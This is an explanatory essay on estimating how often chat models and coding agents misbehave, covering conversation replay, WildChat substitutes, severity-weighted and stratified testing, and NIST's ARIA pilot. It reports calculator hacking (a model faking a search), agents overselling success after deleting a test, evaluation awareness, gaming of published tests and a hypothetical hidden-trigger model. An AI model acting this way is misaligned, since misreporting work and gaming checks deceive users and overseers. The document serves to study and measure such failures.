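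The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. At the real rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations should have shown about 70 cases instead of three, so an unlucky sample can't explain the gap.

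To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the model and messages the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay environment. They measured the effect of using older messages by comparing this replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and with a perfect environment, the worst estimate would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the replay generated answers with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this.

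In April 2026, OpenAI warned that removing identifying details from conversations to protect users' privacy might make the grader flag fabricated facts where there were none, and called the whole procedure experimental. How realistic the replays seem may also vary with the model and the task. GPT-5.2 classified replayed chats as tests about as often as real ones, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from several models.

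Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that replay can reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later used that model to replay older conversations, their automated audit detected the hacking, so the procedure would have revealed it before release. A company could not find a new fault like this by reading its existing logs, which contain only the old model's faults.

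But the detection was retrospective, and calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues call the detection limited evidence, based on one relatively common behaviour. A similar audit could still miss a fault with only three examples.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of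 two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

That is a respectable result for conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat conversations and in deployment. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, the WildChat estimates had errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour in the main study rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, though the difference could be due to chance.

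WildChat has more serious gaps for rare messages. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A fault that appears only after 50 exchanges is therefore unlikely to show up. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid sensitive subjects. With 100,000 conversations, a fault must occur in about 0.003% of answers to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

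Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. One explanation is that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats predicts its behaviour in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as overconfidence and inventing facts drive both rankings. If so, we can infer little about rare failures from the agreement.

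### How rare a failure replay can find

Williams and colleagues write that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. They suggest stratified sampling as a possible remedy, which means running more tests where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling.

Their paper also gives a rate above which an audit should find any new kind of misbehaviour. The calculation assumes that the audit always notices a kind that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one to 5%, each kind may have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times:

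```
P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 conversations) ≤ 5% / 10
rate ≥ 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000
```

At that rate, 20 cases would occur on average. But the researchers examined the 700,000 conversations after GPT-5.4's release. They had only about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay, and the same rule gives a rate of about one in 10,000 for a sample of that size.

OpenAI gives a lower limit on its own page, where it says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This seems to be a looser standard. In a replay of 200,000 messages, behaviour at that rate would occur once on average, and 37% of such replays would contain no example. At a billion messages a day, it would occur 5,000 times a day.

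These limits apply to all traffic combined, so a failure confined to a rare type of message can easily fall below them. For example, if a model gave bad answers to 5% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, the failure would occur in only about one in 200,000 messages overall.

Replaying more conversations lowers the limit, but a larger sample may have to reach further back in time. The researchers found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations, but the best period for estimating common failures may be too short to supply enough examples of rare ones. Even recent conversations may not reflect a sudden change, such as the tenfold rise in election questions to Claude by Election Day.

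Old conversations also come from people using an old model. Suppose a company lets its chatbot send emails for the first time. Few earlier users will have asked it to send an angry message to an employer in the middle of the night, so a replay can show little about how often the new model would do it without checking. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that if old prefixes don't reveal the risks of a new ability, skewing the sample toward risky conversations won't be enough.

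A similar problem can arise without any new ability, because the procedure replaces only one answer. In a long conversation about a delusion, the earlier answers all come from the old model. If that model kept questioning the belief, a replay won't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had gently agreed from the start. The researchers tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That is reassuring about the overall rates, but a fault in the few longest conversations would hardly change those rates.

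### Users missing from the replay

The study of chat models used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, which stay out of the user's history, and conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. It also excluded the API, which other businesses use to build products on the models, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files.

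Williams and colleagues say that their rates best describe the traffic left after exclusions, but they don't say which kinds of user the exclusions remove. A person with paranoid delusions may be more likely than most to refuse to share data, and someone whose abusive partner checks their phone has a good reason to use a Temporary Chat. Leaving out attachments removes people who upload a photo of an injury or screenshots of threats. Leaving out the API removes users of companion apps that other companies run on OpenAI's models, where emotional reliance could well be more common than in ChatGPT.

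Suppose the excluded conversations make up 20% of all traffic but contain half of the messages from people living with an abusive partner. The share of these messages in the replay would then be only 62.5% of their true share (0.5 divided by 0.8). The replay would therefore underestimate the rate of bad answers to them across all traffic by more than a third, even if the model answered the excluded and included messages equally well. If the excluded messages were harder to answer well, the error would be larger. The check after release wouldn't reveal this error, because it leaves out the same conversations.

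If its privacy terms allow, a company could run automated classifiers on the conversations excluded from replay and publish only how common each rare type of message is in them compared with the replayed ones. For people who have refused any such use of their data, the company would have to rely on invented messages or on volunteers who share their conversations.

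## Whether average scores need targeted tests beside them

A replay of real conversations can estimate how often users will meet a common fault, but it leaves some people out and includes very few messages of the rarest types. The case for also running tests aimed at those messages has four premises:

1. Much serious harm comes from rare situations.
2. Test sets that mirror real use contain too few of those situations.
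3. Good behaviour on common messages doesn't guarantee good behaviour on rare ones.
4. Targeted tests can reach the rare situations.

Developers could rely on average scores alone if rare situations caused little harm, or if good behaviour always carried over from common messages to rare ones. The evidence is strongest on what test sets leave out and weakest on how much harm rare situations cause.

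### How much harm comes from rare situations

No one seems to have published a measurement of how the harm from chat models is spread across conversations. The closest data concern coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, December 2026) estimated the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

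| Sessions | Number | Share of estimated cost | Average cost, compared with all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest 1% | 254 | 20% | 20 times |
| Next 9% | 2,286 | 37% | 4 times |
| Other 90% | 22,860 | 43% | about half |

The costs are very uneven across sessions, but the costliest 1% accounted for only a fifth of the total. Preventing every mistake in those 254 sessions would have left most of the cost in place.

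The balance could change with more use. Scheurer and colleagues found that two curves fit the costs best. In a Pareto distribution, larger costs become rarer only slowly and have no upper limit. A cutoff Pareto follows the same pattern up to a point, beyond which larger costs quickly become much rarer. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest one would typically cost about $760,000 under the Pareto and about $10,000 under the cutoff version. Data from 25,400 sessions aren't enough to show which forecast is right.

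A reply to the online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives a reason to expect an upper limit on losses. An insurer, for example, can lose no more than the value of all the buildings it covers. For chat models, the strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. A conversation with someone in crisis may end in a death but rarely endangers more than a few people, whereas working instructions for a biological weapon could be used to kill a great many.

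Apollo's sessions are not chats, and it is easier to put a price on broken software than on the harm a chatbot does by confirming a user's delusion. Rare outcomes can also follow ordinary requests. An agent might make its worst mistake after being asked to tidy up a folder. If most of the serious failures begin this way, a developer should run more tests on ordinary requests, and probing unusual ones will do little good. To find out, someone would have to check how many of the worst sessions began with an unusual request.

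Frequent errors can be serious too. Some of the wrong answers about voting logistics described earlier could have misled a voter, and questions about elections become common close to Election Day.

People who worry about AI catastrophes disagree over a similar question. RohanS argues in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026) that misaligned AI could pose more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe even if it did roughly what developers and users intended on the vast majority of inputs. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt replied, without much confidence, that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. These judgements are about future systems and add little to the evidence on today's chatbots.

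Rare situations therefore probably cause a disproportionate share of serious harm, but nobody has shown that they cause most of it.

### Weighting failures by severity

An aggregate score counts every failure equally, so it can't show whether a few failures cause most of the harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes the severity of a possible harm in what a safety evaluation measures. Weighting each failure is one way to include severity in a total.

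Suppose a model receives three types of message, with the shares and failure rates below. The weights mean that one failure on the rarest type counts as much as 500 failures on common messages.

| Type | Share of messages | Failure rate | Failures per million messages | Severity weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99.89% | 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 999 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
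| Rarest | 0.01% | 30% | 30 | 500 | 15,000 |
| Total | 100% | 0.108% | 1,079 | | 18,499 |

The two rarer types supply about 7% of the failures and about 95% of the harm. This depends on the weights, which are a judgement. Lower weights give a different picture:

| Weights (common, rare, rarest) | Share of harm from the two rarer types |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 7% |
| 1, 2, 10 | 29% |
| 1, 5, 50 | 64% |
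| 1, 50, 500 | 95% |

If a failure on the rare type always counts a tenth as much as one on the rarest type, the two types together account for more than half of the harm once the weight of a failure on the rarest type exceeds about 29.

The weights also affect what a developer should repair. Removing a fifth of the common failures would raise the aggregate score from 99.892% to 99.912%. Halving the failures on the rarest type would raise it only to 99.894%, so a developer guided by the average would work on common messages. With the harm weights of 1, 50 and 500, however, the first repair removes 200 units of harm and the second removes 7,500. The second repair removes more harm whenever a failure on the rarest type is at least 14 times as bad as a common one.

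Scheurer and colleagues warn that total harm can grow even as models misbehave less often, because evaluations and training mostly target common failures that do little damage. Suppose a new model in the example makes 20% fewer mistakes on common messages but fails on 40% of the rarest type, up from 30%. Failures would drop from 1,079 to 889 per million messages, but weighted harm would rise by about a quarter.

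Experts can set the weights by saying how many minor errors they would accept to prevent one serious one. They should do so before anyone sees the results, and the developer should report totals for several sets of weights. A single weight per type is also crude, because one bad answer to a person with a delusion may only be unhelpful, while another may persuade them to stop taking medication.

### Testing each type separately

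A random sample of 10,000 messages from this example would contain about ten of the rare type and about one of the rarest, or possibly none. Automated replay makes larger samples practical for common faults, but collecting 1,000 messages of the rarest type at random would take about 10 million conversations. Even a large sample can be out of date. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test, a trial release to some users, can make an evaluation more like real use but can't account for changes over time.

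Stratified sampling avoids most of this cost. The tester tests each message type separately and then weights the results by each type's share of real use. With the same 10,000 tests, the tester might divide them like this:

| Type | Tests in a random sample | Expected failures | Tests in a stratified sample | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,989 | 10 | 8,000 | 8 |
| Rare | 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 |
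| Rarest | 1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 300 |

Testers can estimate the failure rate on the rarest type of message to within about 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence, from a thousand messages of that type, but they learn almost nothing about it from one.

The stratified sample has 358 failures in 10,000 tests. That is a raw failure rate of 3.6%, about 33 times the true rate for users. Weighting corrects it:

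```
overall rate = 0.9989 × 0.1%  +  0.001 × 5%  +  0.0001 × 30%
             = 0.0999%        +  0.005%      +  0.003%
             = 0.108%
```

This overall rate has a standard error of 0.035 percentage points, slightly higher than the 0.033 from a random sample, because the common type gets fewer tests. But the stratified sample measures weighted harm far more precisely, with a standard error of about 5% of the true value, compared with about 150% for a random sample. Matching that precision would take roughly 10 million random tests. About 74% of random samples would contain no failure on the rarest type and would therefore miss four-fifths of the harm. A random sample with even one such failure would put the harm at more than two and a half times its true value.

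The best division of tests depends on what the tester wants to know. Under a standard rule called Neyman allocation, the number of tests for each type should be proportional to

```
share × severity weight × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))
```

For the plain failure rate, where every weight is 1, the rule assigns 99% of the tests to common messages. For weighted harm, with weights of 1, 50 and 500, it assigns about 48% to common messages, 17% to the rare type and 35% to the rarest. The tester must first run a small pilot to get rough failure rates.

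These calculations require knowing what share of messages each type makes up. Suppose the rarest type's share is three times higher or lower than 0.01%, which is plausible given how hard rare messages are to count. The overall failure rate would change little, ranging from about 0.106% to 0.114%, but weighted harm would range from about 8,500 to 48,500 units per million messages. Running more tests wouldn't narrow that range. If the shares are unknown, the tester can report a failure rate for each type but can't combine them into an overall rate for users.

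The test messages must also be typical of their type. OpenAI chose its mental-health conversations because they were difficult, so multiplying their failure rates by the share of users in crisis would exaggerate how often those users get a bad answer. The weighted total also leaves out failures on any type of message that nobody has listed, because that type gets no tests.

### Whether good behaviour carries over to rare messages

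A model can behave very differently on messages that seem closely related. In the test described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B almost never answered the original request harmfully, but it did so more than a quarter of the time with the worst of 25 rewordings. In OpenAI's tests, the previous version of GPT-5 did far better in conversations about suicide than in those about other severe mental-health symptoms. AI services also failed to answer voting questions more than twice as often in Spanish as in English. The Llama result is the clearest evidence of the three, because OpenAI's sets of conversations may have differed in difficulty and the language figures combine several services, but Llama-3.1-8B is a small model.

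*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) makes a larger comparison between groups of users, based on about 8,600 real coding agent sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce. A judge model looked for agents that oversold their success. One agent, for example, reported that it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. The judge counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant or had significant consequences.

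Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. The pooled rate is about 1.1%, which describes neither group. The difference may have little to do with the users, because the two groups also used different models and probably gave them different work. Even the lower rate can produce many incidents, since coding agents now write a large share of the software that companies use.

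Better average performance may also bring little improvement in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Narayanan (2026) evaluated 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Recent gains in capability had produced only small gains in reliability. An agent could therefore complete more tasks on average and still behave inconsistently when repeating the same task.

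Some evidence suggests that behaviour in ordinary chats carries over to rarer ones. As the previous section described, 11 models ranked in almost the same order on ordinary public chats as in Petri's invented high-stakes conversations. Safety training is meant to carry over in this way, since a model that learns to question false beliefs in ordinary chats may also do so when a user is delusional. But a ranking only compares models with each other, so the best of the 11 could still fail on 30% of messages of some rare type.

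Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses a related problem, context-dependent misalignment, where a model misbehaves only in certain situations. The company argues that the expected harm from unknown severe cases is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

A developer could test many models on the same common and rare message types to measure how well good behaviour on the common ones carries over to the rare ones. If failure rates on common messages accurately predicted those on rare messages, occasional targeted tests would be enough to confirm that the pattern still held. No such comparison across a broad range of chat messages appears to exist, and existing results vary too much for a developer to assume that an average score can replace targeted tests.

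### What targeted tests can reach

Once a tester has chosen a rare type of message, search tools such as STELLAR can often find failures quickly, and low elicitation probabilities can now be estimated from fewer answers. With the steering method described earlier, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from only 500 answers to a message.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that there are enormous numbers of rare problems because the world can vary in so many ways. Each is different, so fixing one doesn't fix the rest. On this view, finding and patching faults will never bring the failure rate close to zero.

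Suppose 10,000 rare message types each make up one in a million messages. Together they are 1% of traffic, and if the model fails on a tenth of them, they produce as many failures as the common type in the worked example. Testing each type 50 times would take half a million tests. A tester who covered 100 types and fixed every fault would remove 1% of these failures.

Repairing one type of failure can also reduce others if the failures share a cause. Training a model not to confirm that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts would probably improve its answers to people who believe their neighbours are doing it. To see how far a repair extends, the developer can test the model on related types of message that were left out of the training. If the failure rates on those types stay the same, the developer will have to repair the faults one by one. Testers can begin with the types of message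 where a bad answer could kill someone.

Some failures may be impossible to provoke in a test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can write "2032" in a message, but that might not be enough evidence to trigger the behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the probability of such behaviour without finding an input that triggers it. Hilton, who works at the center, thinks methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for this than methods that treat it as a closed box. The experiments Hilton described used models with one to four layers, far smaller than any current chatbot, so developers can't yet rely on these estimates in place of tests.

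### When a found failure is evidence of risk

Search can find messages that make a model fail but that hardly any user would send by accident. If users would send a certain string of odd words once in a million billion messages, a service that receives a billion messages a day would receive it about once in 2,700 years.

However, attackers don't choose messages at random, and once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can copy it the same day. Hilton adds that a rare failure can become much more likely when the mix of inputs changes, as it might when a chatbot launches in a new country or gains a new tool. Testers can check whether a failure on an odd message reflects a broader fault by rewriting the message in plain language, varying its details and looking for similar messages in the logs. A failure that disappears after the smallest change matters mainly if an attacker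 might send that exact message.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences are. A count of failures on one type of message therefore doesn't measure risk either, unless we also know what share of all messages are of that type. The 300 failures on the rarest type in the stratified sample show that the model handles those messages badly, but they could correspond to a few failures a year or thousands a day in use, depending on how many people send such messages.

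A tester who doesn't know what share of messages belongs to the rarest type can still work out how large that share would have to be to matter. In the worked example, common messages produce an average of 0.001 units of harm each, and messages of the rarest type produce 0.3 × 500 = 150. The rarest type causes as much harm as all the common messages combined if its share is about one in 150,000. The tester may not be able to tell whether the share is one in 5,000 or one in 20,000, but both are well above that threshold. If a reasonable guess falls near the threshold, measuring the share is more useful than running further tests.

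Another problem is that developers may train on published tests. Anthropic warns in its evaluation guidance that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. This affects broad benchmarks too, but a targeted set is especially vulnerable if it has only a few dozen messages of each type. A developer could train the model on the right answers to all of them without improving how it handles other messages of that type.

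New messages can reveal whether a model was trained on the published ones. Suppose a tester writes 500 new messages by the same procedure used for 500 published ones, and the model fails on 2% of the published set and 12% of the new set. Chance can't explain a gap that large, and training on the published messages is a likely explanation. If both rates are 2%, training may have fixed the general fault, as intended. Keeping all the messages secret would prevent gaming but also prevent outsiders from checking their quality. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a batch of old messages after each release while keeping a new batch private.

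### Combining averages, targeted tests and people

Anthropic writes that safety evaluations help it decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it, and what safety training and research should focus on next. These decisions require different information. A failure found by searching can be useful for training even if nobody knows how common it is. To decide whether to release a model, developers need to know how often it fails in real use, with the most severe failures reported separately because an average can hide them.

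Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a check of whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. The result doesn't show how often users send that input, so the developer has to get this from usage data. The guidance covers both people who knowingly ask for something harmful and people who innocently ask for something high-risk, such as the right dose of a drug. Dose questions are probably common, but questions from people who take an interacting medicine or are treating a small baby will be much rarer. A tester could include dose questions in the averaged set as often as users ask them, then write a separate set about interactions and babies.

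The pilot of NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) combined three kinds of test. It covered three tasks: giving information about a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. Each application went through model testing, with a fixed set of prompts; red teaming, in which people tried to make it break its rules; and field testing, in which people used it for the task as they normally might. Annotators assessed 508 conversations, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

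NIST gives example scores for three applications, each on a different task. They run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because their tasks differ. A different kind of test gave the highest score in each row. The fixed prompts alone would have made the travel planner look much less risky than it did when people used it. In every row the combined score equals the highest of the three, so a good result on one kind of test can't cancel a bad result on another. A plain average would have lowered the meal planner's score from 6.30 to 4.16.

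Part of the variation comes from who gave the scores. The fixed prompts had no human users to fill in a questionnaire. If we count only the annotators' labels, the television application gets its highest score in red teaming, at 3.75 compared with 3.58 in field testing.

A few well-chosen messages can expose risks that a larger amount of ordinary use does not. This may explain why the fixed set looked worst for meal planning. It had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, but they included a nut allergy, a guest with coeliac disease and a request for the meat to be as raw as possible. Field testers brought their own dietary needs, many of which may have been easier to meet.

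NIST's pilot was too small to measure rare failures, and people instructed to plan a trip don't behave like the full range of a chatbot's users. But parts of it would be easy to copy. NIST counted both releasing prohibited information and withholding permitted information as violations, so an application couldn't pass by refusing everything. After each session, NIST also asked red teamers whether they had produced any harmful results outside the assigned scenario, which can reveal message types the organisers hadn't thought to list.
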